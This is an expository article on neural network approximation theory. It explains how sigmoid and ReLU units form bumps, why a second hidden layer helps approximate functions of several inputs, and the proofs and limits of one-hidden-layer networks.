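# Sigmoid bumps and the value of depth: how a second hidden layer helps neural networks approximate functions

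## What does it mean for a neural network to approximate a function?

A neural network is a formula that turns a list of numbers into an output number by repeating one simple operation many times. A function is any rule that assigns an output to each input. A network therefore computes a function, and people usually build a network to match some other function. In 1987, for example, Lapedes and Farber, in *How Neural Nets Work*, used a network to forecast a chaotic time series. The inputs were a few past values of the series, the output was a value some steps ahead, and the target was the unknown rule connecting the two. Training a network means adjusting the numbers in its formula called weights and biases until its outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples.

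Setting training aside, approximation theory studies which functions such a formula can come close to for some choice of the weights, and how large the formula has to be. Its best-known result, the universal approximation theorem, is that a single layer of the basic elements can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough. Much of the later work is about what a second layer and further layers add.

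### Units and layers

The basic element is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its d inputs x₁, …, x_d by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ (the activation) to the total. Its output is

σ(w·x + b), where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

The classic activation is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 1/2 at z = 0. Most current networks and most recent theorems instead use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and equals z otherwise.

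With one input, the midpoint of a sigmoid unit's curve is at x = −b/w, where wx + b = 0, and the slope there is w/4. If w grows while −b/w stays fixed, the curve steepens until it is nearly a step, 0 on one side of the midpoint and 1 on the other. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, uses w = 999 in its worked example and from then on treats the unit as an exact step. This is a fair simplification, because a sigmoid unit is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 once x is about 4.6/w from the midpoint, which is less than 0.005 for w = 999. At the midpoint, the value remains 1/2 however large the weight. The limit is a step unit, the threshold element that McCulloch and Pitts proposed in 1943 as a model of a nerve cell.

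With several inputs, the output of a unit depends on x only through the number w·x, so it changes in the direction of w and stays constant in every direction perpendicular to w. Such functions are commonly called ridge functions (Hutter, *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*). For two inputs, the graph of a step unit is a cliff that runs in a straight line across the plane.

A hidden layer is a set of units that all receive the same inputs and pass their outputs on to further units. The output of the whole network is usually linear, meaning a plain weighted sum with no activation, so that it can take values outside the range from 0 to 1. With one hidden layer of m units the network computes

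F(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to m.

The "exclusive or" of two binary inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, shows what the hidden layer is for. A single step unit can't compute it, because no straight line separates the input pairs with answer 1 from those with answer 0. Two hidden step units are enough. One switches on when x₁ + x₂ reaches 0.5 and the other when it reaches 1.5, and the output is the first minus the second.

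With two hidden layers, of r and s units, the formula becomes

F(x) = Σₖ aₖ σ( Σᵢ vₖᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + cₖ ), with i from 1 to r and k from 1 to s.

The expression inside the outer σ is a one-hidden-layer network plus a bias. A unit in the second layer therefore applies its activation to a function that may vary in many directions, and its output need not be a ridge function.

The width of a network is the number of units in its largest hidden layer, and its size is the total number of hidden units. Networks of the same size can have different numbers of adjustable parameters. With ten inputs, a network with 100 units in one hidden layer has 1,200 weights and biases. A network with two layers of 50 units has 3,150, because every unit in the second layer connects to every unit in the first. A comparison between shallow and deep networks can therefore give different results depending on whether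 size or the number of parameters is held fixed.

Authors count layers in different ways. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, count only hidden layers, so they call a network with one hidden layer a one-layer network. Others also count the output and call it a two-layer network. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, counts the inputs as well and calls it a three-layer network. Reed and Marks (1999), in *MLP Representational Capabilities*, recommend stating the number of hidden layers. From here on, layer counts include only hidden layers, so a "two-layer representation" has two hidden layers. In theorems from the literature, "depth k" usually means k − 1 hidden layers.

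### Measuring the error

Saying that a network F approximates a target f requires a measure of the distance between them, and two measures are most common. The uniform error is the largest value of |F(x) − f(x)| over the domain. The L2 error is the average of (F(x) − f(x))² when x comes from a stated probability distribution (some authors take the square root of this average).

If the uniform error is ε, the L2 error is at most ε² under every distribution, but a small L2 error doesn't guarantee a small uniform error. For example, when a single sigmoid unit σ(wx) approximates a step at 0 on the interval from −1 to 1, the uniform error is 1/2, and no choice of w reduces it because a continuous function can't match the jump. The L2 error under the uniform distribution is about 0.19/w, which can be made as small as we like by increasing w.

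Whether a network can approximate a function depends on the domain. The output of a sigmoid network with one hidden layer never exceeds |a₁| + … + |a_m|, so the network can easily approximate f(x) = x on [0, 1] but not on the whole real line. The theorems therefore assume a compact (closed and bounded) domain, usually the cube [0, 1]^d, and guarantee nothing about the network's output outside it.

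The L2 error depends just as much on the input distribution. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) describes this distribution as the relative frequency with which input patterns occur, so errors on rare patterns count for little. In high dimension, even a region with long sides can have little probability. For example, removing a margin of 0.05 from every side of the 100-dimensional unit cube leaves an inner cube with side length 0.9, but under the uniform distribution this inner cube contains fewer than 3 points in 100,000. A network could be off by 1 throughout the inner cube and hardly raise its L2 error.

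A proof that some network approximates a function is therefore stronger when it bounds the uniform error. To prove that no small network can do so, it is stronger to show that none achieves even a small L2 error, though that result holds only for the distribution used to measure the error.

The difficulty of approximating a function also depends on how fast it can change. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the domain, where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance. The constant is 15 for sin(15x) and |w|/4 for a sigmoid unit with one input. Some continuous functions, such as √x, have no Lipschitz constant, in this case because √x becomes infinitely steep at 0. If we know f at one point, its value anywhere within distance h differs by at most Lh. Mukherjee and Talukdar show that in one dimension, this bound gives a uniform error of at most ε with L/ε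 step units, rounded up.

### The universal approximation theorem

The simplest form of the theorem assumes a continuous activation function that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. For every continuous function f on the cube [0, 1]^d and every ε > 0, there is a network F with one hidden layer of such units that differs from f by less than ε at every point of the cube.

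Three groups proved versions of the universal approximation theorem in papers that journals received between May and October 1988 and published in 1989. Funahashi assumed a bounded, increasing activation and allowed any compact domain. Hornik and colleagues assumed an activation that never decreases but allowed it to jump, so their result also covers step units. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, dropped the requirement that the activation increase.

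The proofs have little in common. Funahashi wrote the target as an integral, which is in effect a network with infinitely many units, and then replaced the integral with a finite sum. Hornik and colleagues first allowed units to be multiplied together so they could apply a classical theorem on approximation by sums and products, and then used cosines to remove the products.

Cybenko argued by contradiction. Suppose the networks stayed a fixed distance away from some continuous function. Standard results about spaces of functions then imply that there is a nonzero signed measure, a way of spreading positive and negative mass over the cube, against which every possible unit integrates to zero. As the weights grow, the units turn into steps, so the measure must assign total mass zero to the part of the cube on either side of any flat cut. A short calculation with Fourier transforms shows that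 only the zero measure does this, which contradicts the assumption. The proof never constructs a network, so it doesn't show how many units the approximating network has.

Later work stripped the conditions on the activation down to one. Hornik (1991) showed that it need only be bounded and non-constant, with continuity required as well for uniform error. That still left out the ReLU, which is unbounded. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, then found the exact condition: a continuous activation works if and only if it is not a polynomial. (Hutter credits the first proof of this to the mathematician Laurent Schwartz, in 1944.)

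One half of the equivalence, that polynomial activations are not enough, is easy to show. For example, if σ(z) = z², every weighted sum of units is a polynomial of degree at most two, no matter how many units there are, so it cannot approximate a curve with three humps. The other half, that nonpolynomial activations are enough, requires biases. Leshno and colleagues give the example of the activation sin(z) with all biases at zero. Every such network is an odd function, meaning F(−x) = −F(x), so it cannot approximate cos(x) on the interval from −1 to 1.

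The 1989 theorem needs only one hidden layer, but earlier arguments used two. Lapedes and Farber argued in 1987 that a network with two hidden layers can build a surface by adding localized bumps. Hornik and colleagues credit le Cun with a two-hidden-layer result from the same year, and Cybenko gave a constructive proof for two hidden layers in a 1988 technical report.

### Existence, size and training

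Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that is not a deterministic function of the input. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not how many hidden units it needs or how to learn its weights.

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes an analogous theorem for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, so universality, which guarantees only that a good approximation exists, does little to explain why one design works better than another.

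It is harder to say how large the network must be. Cybenko placed no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. He suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms" because of the curse of dimensionality, the tendency of the required number of units to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) notes that with two or more inputs, no fixed width in a single hidden layer is enough to approximate all continuous functions to every accuracy.

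Even when good weights exist, training has to find them. Training methods adjust the weights step by step, following the slope of the error, and the units that make existence proofs easy can be the worst ones to train. A step unit is flat on both sides of its threshold, so a small change in its weights usually doesn't change its output. A sigmoid unit with a weight of 1,000 is nearly as bad, because its slope is below 10^(−40) at a distance of 0.1 from the midpoint. Lapedes and Farber's argument assumed that training reaches the best possible weights or something close to them, which happened in their examples but, they wrote, "is never guaranteed".

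A network that fits its training examples may still do badly on new inputs. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) treats this problem, generalization, separately from approximation and optimization. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) lists efficiency, training and generalization as things that approximation theorems do not guarantee.

Some network with one hidden layer can already approximate the function, so any argument for a second layer has to rest on the network's size or its training. In a remark after his theorem, Funahashi left for future study whether networks with more layers could reach the same error with fewer units or connections.

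## How do sigmoid units form bumps, and how do bumps add up to any function?

An argument with bumps builds the network explicitly, unlike Cybenko's proof. Subtracting one sigmoid unit from another makes a bump. Bumps are set side by side over the domain, each with the height of the target function at that place. This takes one hidden layer when the function has one input, but the direct version takes two hidden layers when it has more.

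### One input

Take two sigmoid units with the same weight w > 0, the first with its midpoint at a and the second with its midpoint at b > a, and subtract the second from the first:

B(x) = σ(w(x − a)) − σ(w(x − b)).

Far to the left both units are near 0, and far to the right both are near 1, so the difference is close to zero on either side. Between a and b the first unit is on and the second is still off. The peak lies halfway between a and b. There the inputs to the two sigmoids are w(b − a)/2 and −w(b − a)/2, and since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the height of the peak is

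2σ(w(b − a)/2) − 1 = tanh(w(b − a)/4).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The bump's height depends only on the product of weight and width. A bump of width 0.2 reaches tanh(1), or about 0.76, when w = 20. When w = 1000, it reaches tanh(50), which is less than 10^(−43) below 1.

The area under the bump is b − a whatever the weight, so a lower bump is also wider. At w = 20, about a third of the area lies outside the interval from a to b. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule for choosing a weight that keeps the bump close to this interval. If the sigmoid is within a tolerance θ of 0 or 1 for inputs below −D or above D, and each edge of the bump may be up to ε wide, then w = 2D/ε is enough. For θ = 0.01, an edge 0.2 wide needs a weight of about 46.

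The output layer gives the bump a height h by multiplying the two units by h and −h. Nielsen, in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal cells and assigns a pair of units to each. With N = 5, the edges are at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. Every first-layer weight is set to 1,000, which leaves only the five heights to choose. The network is then a lookup table that returns the height stored for the cell containing x. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the same bumps, each a difference of two steps, to explain why one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of one variable.

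Half of these units are redundant. Suppose a bump of height h₁ ends at the point s and a bump of height h₂ begins there. The first contributes −h₁σ(w(x − s)) to the output and the second h₂σ(w(x − s)). Both terms contain the same unit, so one unit with output weight h₂ − h₁ can replace the two. Merging every shared edge this way turns the row of bumps into a staircase, in which each unit changes the output by the difference between neighbouring heights. As x crosses s, the output moves from h₁ to h₂ and stays between them, so there is no gap between neighbouring bumps.

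For example, take f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1 and an allowed error of 0.05. With 20 cells of width 0.05, the function changes most in the last cell, from 0.9025 to 1. If the height in each cell is halfway between the values of f at its two ends, the error there is at most 0.04875. (With 19 equal cells it would be 0.051, just too much.) As separate bumps, the 20 cells take 40 units. As a staircase they take 19, because the step at 0 is on throughout the interval and an output bias can replace it, while the step at 1 has no effect inside the interval. The network is

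F(x) = 0.00125 + Σᵢ (sᵢ/10) σ(w(x − sᵢ)), with sᵢ = i/20 and i from 1 to 19.

The steps get taller towards the right because x² gets steeper.

Cells of unequal width can approximate x² with fewer units than equal cells. The general bound of L/ε step units gives 40 for x² and ε = 0.05. Telgarsky (2021) notes in *Deep learning theory lecture notes* that the construction behind this bound uses units even on stretches where the function is flat. We can use fewer by adding a step only where the function has changed enough to require one. Since x² rises from 0 to 1 and each stair can cover a rise of 0.1, ten stairs are enough. They require nine units, with midpoints at √0.1, √0.2 and so on up to √0.9.

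A network doesn't need steep units to approximate well, although they make the argument easy to check. At x = 0.91, the 19-unit network has an error of 0.028 when w = 1000 but only 0.005 when w = 100, because gentler sigmoids smooth the stairs into a ramp that follows the curve.

### Two inputs

With two inputs x and y, the pair σ(w(x − 0.3)) − σ(w(x − 0.7)) does not depend on y. Its graph is a ridge of height 1 over the strip where x lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and it extends forever in both y directions. One pair of units can therefore no longer change the output in just one place. Telgarsky solves this by adding another layer.

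The additional layer is the step that Lapedes and Farber added in 1987. They first make a ridge from two sigmoid units with the same orientation, different positions and output weights of opposite sign. Then they add a second ridge at right angles to the first. For the square where both inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7, the sum of the four units is

S(x, y) = σ(w(x − 0.3)) − σ(w(x − 0.7)) + σ(w(y − 0.3)) − σ(w(y − 0.7)).

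When w is large, S is 2 on the square where the ridges cross, 1 on the four arms of the cross, and 0 everywhere else. Lapedes and Farber call this shape a pseudo-bump. It has a peak in the right place, but the arms keep it from being a true bump.

A unit in the second hidden layer removes the arms. It takes S, subtracts a threshold of 3/2 (midway between the heights of the arms and the peak), multiplies the result by a large number called the gain, and applies the sigmoid again. With a gain of 20, its output is σ(20(S − 3/2)).

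| Region | S | Output at gain 10 | Output at gain 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 2 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |
| Arms | 1 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0.0000003 | about 10^(−13) |

The output is now a true bump, close to 1 on the square and close to 0 everywhere else. The output layer can scale it to any height. Each bump uses four units in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

Nielsen presents the same construction as a tower on a plateau. He puts the gain into the weights between the two hidden layers, h and −h, and sets the bias of the second-layer unit to −3h/2. His picture uses h = 10, which corresponds to the column for gain 10.

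Both layers have to be steep enough. If the square has sides of 0.2 and the first-layer weight is only 20, each ridge is 0.76 high. S then reaches 1.52 at the centre, barely above the threshold, so the bump peaks at only 0.61, even with a gain of 20.

Each bump also needs its own second-layer unit. Suppose the target is 1 on two small squares, one at the bottom left of the domain and one at the top right, and 0 elsewhere. If a network adds the two pseudo-bumps, the total is 2 on both squares. But it is also 2 at the top left and bottom right, where the strips through one square cross the strips through the other, so no single threshold on the total can separate the two squares from these other two places. A threshold at the output can therefore replace the second hidden layer for one bump but not for this pair, although Lapedes and Farber suggest that it can when the answers are only yes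 or no.

### More inputs and other shapes

With m inputs, a bump takes 2m units in the first hidden layer, one pair for each input, and one unit in the second. The m ridges formed by these pairs add up to m inside the box and at most m − 1 outside it, where at least one input is out of range. The second-layer unit's threshold is set midway between these values, at m − 1/2. In Nielsen's notation, its bias is −(m − 1/2)h, which is −5h/2 for three inputs.

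If every ridge reached its full height, the sum would stay half a unit away from the threshold on either side, however many inputs there were. But the ridges fall slightly short, and these shortfalls in the first layer add up as the number of inputs, m, grows. With three inputs, the same box with sides of 0.2 and a weight of 20 has a sum of 2.28 at its centre, below the threshold of 2.5. At a gain of 20 the output there is 0.013, so the bump has practically vanished. A modest increase in w fixes this, because each ridge approaches its full height exponentially fast as w grows. For 100 inputs and sides of 0.2, a weight slightly above 60 brings the centre over the threshold, and in general the necessary weight grows only logarithmically with m.

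The second-layer unit computes a logical AND. Each ridge indicates whether a particular input lies in its range, and the unit switches on only if all m inputs are in range. Wang and colleagues write the AND of two values X and Y, each 0 or 1, as a step unit applied to X + Y − 1.5, with the same threshold of 3/2 as before.

An AND can combine any number of conditions, and the edges they define can run in any direction. A first-layer step unit with weights w and bias b outputs 1 when x lies on one side of the line w·x + b = 0, and 0 when it lies on the other. A second-layer unit with threshold k − 1/2 computes the AND of k such units, so it outputs 1 exactly where they all do. That region is a convex polygon with k sides, or its counterpart in higher dimensions. Hutter gives the formula for any closed region of this kind and notes that sigmoid units approach it as their weights grow. For example,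 the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs three first-layer units, for the conditions x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1, and one second-layer unit with threshold 5/2. These four units are one fewer than a square bump needs.

Reed and Marks trace this picture to Lippmann, who used it for classification in 1987. The first layer cuts the space into half-spaces, the second layer combines them into convex regions with AND, and the output unit joins the regions into any shape with OR. To approximate a continuous function, the output layer instead adds the regions with suitable weights.

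Other activations can also form bumps. Nielsen observes that any activation works if it approaches one value for very large positive inputs and a different value for very large negative inputs, because large weights then turn it into a step. The ReLU keeps growing for positive inputs, but the difference of two shifted ReLUs levels off. Telgarsky builds each ridge from four ReLUs. Two ramp up from 0 to 1 over a short distance γ just before the range begins, and two ramp back down to 0 over a distance γ just after it ends. The second-layer unit applies a ReLU to the sum of the d ridges minus (d − 1), where d is the number of inputs. The resulting bump is exactly 1 on the box and exactly 0 wherever some coordinate is more than γ outside it, so it is inexact only in a thin shell around the box.

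### Adding the bumps

Sums of bumps can approximate any continuous function f on a closed and bounded domain, such as the cube [0, 1]^m. Because f is continuous on this domain, for any ε > 0 there is a distance δ such that f changes by at most ε when no input changes by more than δ. We can divide the cube into boxes with sides no longer than δ and give each box a bump whose height is the value of f at some point in that box. If each bump had exactly this height throughout its own box and were 0 elsewhere, their sum would differ from f by at most ε everywhere.

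For example, we can approximate f(x, y) = xy on the unit square with 100 perfect bumps, one for each cell of a 10 by 10 grid. Each bump's height is halfway between the function's smallest and largest values in its cell. The function changes most in the top right cell, from 0.81 to 1, so the error is at most 0.095. Halving the side of the cells would roughly halve the error and quadruple the number of bumps. With more inputs, the number of bumps rises much faster, and a later section gives the full count for a grid.

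Lapedes and Farber compare the procedure to Fourier analysis, which builds a curve from waves, each half-period of a wave being a bump. They note that it is closer to approximation by B-splines, which are smooth local bumps with a fixed shape. They also point out that forming bumps from sigmoids takes extra units that a different design could avoid, and they propose units that are Gaussian bumps from the start. They don't say how many units this would save. A Gaussian unit already falls off in every direction, so it would need neither the pairs of sigmoids nor the second layer.

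So far we have treated the bumps as perfect. Sigmoid bumps differ from perfect ones in two ways, only one of which is easy to control.

### Leakage between bumps

A sigmoid never reaches 0, so every bump contributes a little at every point of the domain. A fine grid has many bumps, so these small contributions can add up.

In two dimensions, a point well inside one cell of an n × n grid lies on an arm of every other bump in its row and column. If all heights are at most 1, each of these 2(n − 1) bumps contributes up to σ(−g/2), where g is the gain. For n = 10 and a gain of 10, the contributions can total 18 × 0.0067, or about 0.12, which is more than the error of 0.095 from the grid itself. Nielsen's gain of 10 is therefore too low for a hundred towers, although it makes a convincing picture of one. At a gain of 20, the total falls to 0.0008.

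The same count works for m inputs. A bump whose cell differs from the point's cell in one coordinate leaks σ(−g/2). If it differs in two, it leaks σ(−3g/2), which is about e^g times smaller. Far more cells differ in several coordinates than in one, but when the gain is large enough their combined leakage is comparatively small, and the total is close to m(n − 1)e^(−g/2). With ten inputs and ten cells per side, the grid has ten billion bumps, yet at a gain of 20 their combined leakage at a point well inside a cell is only about 0.004. The gain therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of mn, which requires larger weights but no extra units.

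### The dip at the corners

The other fault appears where cells meet. The first case is a point on the wall between two neighbouring cells, far from any corner. If the wall is vertical and s is the value of the steep sigmoid that switches from 0 to 1 across it, the ridge in the x direction is 1 − s for the left cell and s for the right cell. The ridge in the y direction is 1 for both. After subtracting the threshold, the inputs to the two second-layer units are 1/2 − s and s − 1/2. These are equal and opposite, so the units' outputs add up to exactly 1. As in one dimension, the output passes smoothly from one height to the other.

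At a point where four cells meet, this balance fails. The point is on the edge of each cell's x ridge and y ridge, so both ridges equal 1/2 there. They sum to 1, which is below the threshold of 3/2, so all four bumps are off. At a gain of 20, the four outputs add up to about 0.0002. In the example of f(x, y) = xy, the target at the corner (0.9, 0.9) is 0.81, but the network's output is almost 0.

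Changing the weights does not remove the dip. A higher gain makes it deeper, because it pushes four values that are below the threshold closer to zero. Steeper first-layer units make the dip narrower but no shallower. With w = 1000 and a gain of 20, the output on a wall is still below half its proper value at a distance of 0.0028 from a corner, and it recovers almost fully by 0.005. Making w ten times larger shrinks these distances by a factor of ten but does not change the value at the corner.

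A different threshold doesn't help either. The second-layer unit receives only the sum S, which is 1 both at the corner of a cell and along the arms, so the unit's output is the same in both places. If it returned 1/4, so that four bumps added up to 1 at the corner, every bump would also have arms of height 1/4 running across the whole domain.

With more inputs, the dips cover larger sets. At a point on k walls, the sum for each adjoining cell is m − k/2. When k = 1, this equals the threshold, and each of the two neighbouring bumps has half its height. When k is 2 or more, the sum is below the threshold and the bumps vanish, so in three dimensions the output drops toward zero along every line where four boxes meet and at every corner where eight meet.

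How much the dips matter depends on how we measure error. The 10 by 10 grid has 81 interior corners. With w = 1000, each dip fits almost entirely into a square with sides of 0.01, so together the dips cover less than 1 percent of the domain, and steeper units make that share as small as we like. The dips therefore add little to the L2 error, but the uniform error stays near the size of the function itself.

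Telgarsky's ReLU bumps fail at the same places, but there the sum is too high instead of too low. Each bump is exactly 1 up to and including its edge, so at a corner all four bumps equal 1 and their sum is four times too high. He proves his theorem only for the average absolute error, a restriction he calls disappointing.

### Repairs

Nielsen calls the narrow zones where a sigmoid is not yet a step "windows of failure", and proposes to average them away. He replaces the single grid of bumps that approximates f with M grids, each of which approximates f/M and is shifted a little relative to the last. He does this for one input, where, as the staircase shows, neighbouring bumps already join without a gap. He says that the same idea works with more inputs but does not mention the corners, which are where the averaging is needed.

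For two inputs, we shift each grid by 1/M of a cell along both axes. If the dips are narrow enough, any point lies in a dip of at most one grid. The other M − 1 grids each contribute a good approximation to f/M, and the faulty one contributes between 0 and roughly the right amount. The error is then at most about ε plus 1/M times the largest value of |f|. Reducing the second term to 0.01 for f(x, y) = xy requires 100 grids. With cells of width 0.1, the shift is 0.001, so the dips must be narrower than that, which requires a first-layer weight of about 10,000.

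When the number of inputs m is larger, one point can lie in the dips of several grids. A dip requires two coordinates near walls of the same grid, and each coordinate can be near a wall of only one grid, so at most m/2 grids have a dip at any point. The error then contains (m/2)/M instead of 1/M, so M must grow in proportion to m. The output layer does the averaging, so the repaired network still has two hidden layers. It therefore approximates any continuous function in uniform error, using M times the original number of bumps.

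Taking a median is more efficient than averaging. The median of three values discards a wrong one as long as the other two are right, whereas an average only dilutes it. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020), by Lu, Shen and colleagues, uses medians to handle the "trifling region", the thin strips between cells where a ReLU network can't follow a jump. *On Enhancing Expressive Power via Compositions of Single Fixed-Size ReLU Network* (2023) states the lemma for any function g that is within ε of f outside strips of width δ. The method evaluates g at a point and at two copies shifted by δ to either side along the first coordinate, then keeps the middle value. If δ is at most a third of a cell, at least two of the three points avoid the strips that belong to that coordinate. The method repeats this step for each coordinate in turn. The final error is at most ε + d·ω(δ) everywhere,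 where d is the number of inputs and ω(δ) is the most that f can change over a distance δ.

For f(x, y) = xy and δ = 0.01, the second term is less than 0.03. The method uses nine shifted copies of the network, whereas averaging would need about 35 grids for the same guarantee. However, the network must be deeper, because ReLU units need extra layers to compute a median exactly. The version by Lu, Shen and colleagues adds two layers for each coordinate. *Approximating Smooth Functionals with ReLU Networks* (2026) applies the same method with a different shift for each coordinate.

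Wang and colleagues avoid the gaps by letting boxes overlap. They cut the range of f into thin horizontal slices. For each slice, they cover the region where f lies above it with slightly oversized boxes, then apply another threshold, at 1/2, to the sum of the bumps. This threshold acts as an OR, so a point counts as covered whether it lies in one box or in four. Adding up the slices gives f. The construction takes a third hidden layer, but the result is stronger than ordinary approximation because simple interval arithmetic on the network yields nearly the exact range of f over a whole box of inputs. This helps prove that small changes to an input can't change a classifier's answer.

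*Geometric separation and constructive universal approximation with two hidden layers* (Sung, 2026) uses only two hidden layers and no grid. Sung starts with a hole instead of a bump. The hole is a sum of first-layer units that is close to 0 near a chosen point and larger away from it. It has the same defect as the pseudo-bump, since the sum is too low along slabs that run through the hole parallel to the axes. Sung averages many rotated copies of the hole, so a distant point lies in a slab for only a small share of the rotations, and the average is nearly the same in all directions.

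The second layer uses these holes to separate the places where f is low from the places where it is high. N small balls, each around the centre of one hole, cover the region where f lies in the bottom third of its range. For each hole, a second-layer unit gives a value near 0 inside the ball and near 1 wherever f lies in the top third of its range. The average of the N units is near 1 on the high region and at most about 1 − 1/N on the low region. Subtracting a suitable multiple of this average from f leaves a remainder with a smaller range. Sung repeats this step on the remainder until what is left is nearly constant. The sum of all the corrections is a network with two hidden layers that is close to f at every point of the domain.

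The proof covers sigmoid and ReLU units and any closed and bounded domain, but Sung warns that the width can be very large. Each round is guaranteed to shrink the range by only a fraction smaller than 1/(3N), where N is the number of balls, so many rounds may be needed. If every round needed 100 balls, it would take more than 200 rounds to guarantee that the error halves, and each round would add 100 second-layer units plus all the rotated copies beneath them.

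## Can a single hidden layer make a bump?

With two or more inputs, a network with one hidden layer can approximate a bump as closely as we like on any bounded domain, given enough units, but it can never equal a bump on the whole space with finitely many units. The approximation follows from the universal approximation theorem, because a bump is a continuous function. Several authors have proved that one hidden layer cannot make a bump exactly, and the direct construction needed a second hidden layer as soon as there were two inputs. These results don't contradict the theorem, which only guarantees approximation on a bounded domain.

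### Why the arms never cancel

Every first-layer unit computes a ridge function, which stays constant in some direction. Suppose F is the sum of two ridges on the plane, f₁(a₁·x) + f₂(a₂·x). Let v₁ be a vector perpendicular to a₁, and v₂ a vector perpendicular to a₂. A move by v₁ leaves the first ridge unchanged, and a move by v₂ leaves the second unchanged. At the four corners of the parallelogram with sides v₁ and v₂, therefore,

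F(x) − F(x + v₁) − F(x + v₂) + F(x + v₁ + v₂) = 0.

The first ridge has the same value in the first two terms, which have opposite signs, so it cancels. It also cancels between the last two terms. The second ridge cancels between the first and third terms and between the second and fourth.

The pseudo-bump made by two crossed ridges satisfies this rule. Its value is 2 at the centre, 1 on each arm and 0 away from both, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A true bump would give 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so no two ridges can add up to a true bump, whatever their profiles.

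Van Nuland (2024), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, extends the argument to m ridges. Each ridge again has a vector vⱼ along which it is constant. Adding every possible selection of these vectors to x gives 2^m points, and with alternating signs the values of F at these points sum to zero. If each vector is longer than all the earlier ones together, no nonempty selection adds up to zero. Multiplying all the vectors by a growing number t then leaves x in place and moves the other 2^m − 1 points off to infinity. If F tends to 0 far away, F(x) equals a sum of terms that all tend to 0, so F(x) = 0. Since x was arbitrary, F is zero everywhere.

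This proof doesn't depend on the activation, and it holds even if every unit has a different one. For example, *Fully Deterministic Shallow Neural Networks with Localized Activations* (2026) describes how subtracting two shifted sigmoids gives an activation that decays on both sides. With several inputs, though, a unit with that activation still produces an infinitely long ridge.

A similar argument shows that if F is a non-zero sum of ridges, the integral of |F|^p over the whole space is infinite for every p > 0. *Approximation capabilities of neural networks on unbounded domains* (2019) proves the corresponding result on a half-plane for sigmoid and ReLU networks, with p ≥ 1. The result fails on a quadrant, where x and y cannot be negative. There, a single step unit that is on when x + y ≤ 1 is non-zero only on a triangle, because the edges of the quadrant cut off the rest of the region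 x + y ≤ 1.

### Lowering the arms

One hidden layer can't remove the arms, but it can spread them over many directions. If N ridges of height 1/N pass through the same point at equally spaced angles, they add up to 1 there, and far away each arm is only 1/N high.

Closer in, the ridges overlap and form a skirt around the peak. If each ridge extends a distance a to either side of its centre line, a fraction of about (2/π) arcsin(a/R) of the ridges cover a point at distance R from the peak. This is a third at R = 2a and still 6 percent at R = 10a. Van Nuland shows that the skirt falls off faster, like 1/R³ instead of 1/R, if each ridge has dips at its sides that bring the total area under its profile to zero.

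Averages of this kind lead to a theorem that one hidden layer with sigmoids, the ReLU or most other common activations can uniformly approximate, over the whole space, every continuous function that tends to 0 at infinity. A network can therefore be within 0.01 of a bump at every point of the plane. But it still has arms that go on forever, so the integral of its absolute error over the plane is infinite.

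The hole in Sung's construction is an average of this kind. For any closed set A and any point p outside it, Sung's lemma gives a network with one hidden layer whose output is below ε at p, above 1 − ε on all of A, and between 0 and 1 everywhere. The set A can be unbounded because each profile rises with distance from p, so the average also rises along every ray from p. If the output is above 1 − ε on one sphere around p, it is also above 1 − ε everywhere outside that sphere.

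High accuracy takes many units. With two inputs, keeping the error to 0.01 at distance 1 from p requires strips no more than about 0.03 wide. Because each arm contributes 1/N, it also requires at least 100 directions, which means at least 200 sigmoid units. The square bump with two hidden layers has five units, and increasing the weights is enough to reduce its error away from the edges.

More inputs make the average harder to approximate. Sung averages over all rotations of the space and replaces this average with a finite sum. For ten inputs, the rotations form a set of dimension 45. A ridge depends only on its own direction, so covering the sphere of directions, which has dimension 9, would be enough. Even that takes many ridges, and a later section describes functions for which one hidden layer provably needs exponentially many units.

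With Sung's second hidden layer, the first layer only has to make a hole that is below 1/3 near p and above 2/3 on A, because the second-layer unit amplifies the difference. The number of rotated copies in a hole no longer depends on ε, which affects only the weights of the second-layer unit. In two dimensions, three strips at 60-degree angles to one another can keep the arms down to a third of the peak.

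A network doesn't need a second hidden layer if it only has to be right at finitely many points. Sung gives each point its own bump, an upside-down hole narrow enough to be almost zero at all the other points. The outer parts of the bumps still overlap between the points, but the network doesn't have to be right there.

### A fixed number of units

Chui, Li and Mhaskar (1994), in *Neural networks for localized approximation*, proved that networks with one hidden layer of step units cannot provide localized approximation in more than one dimension, but networks with two hidden layers can. People usually cite this result for the weakness of one hidden layer, and the number of units is central to it.

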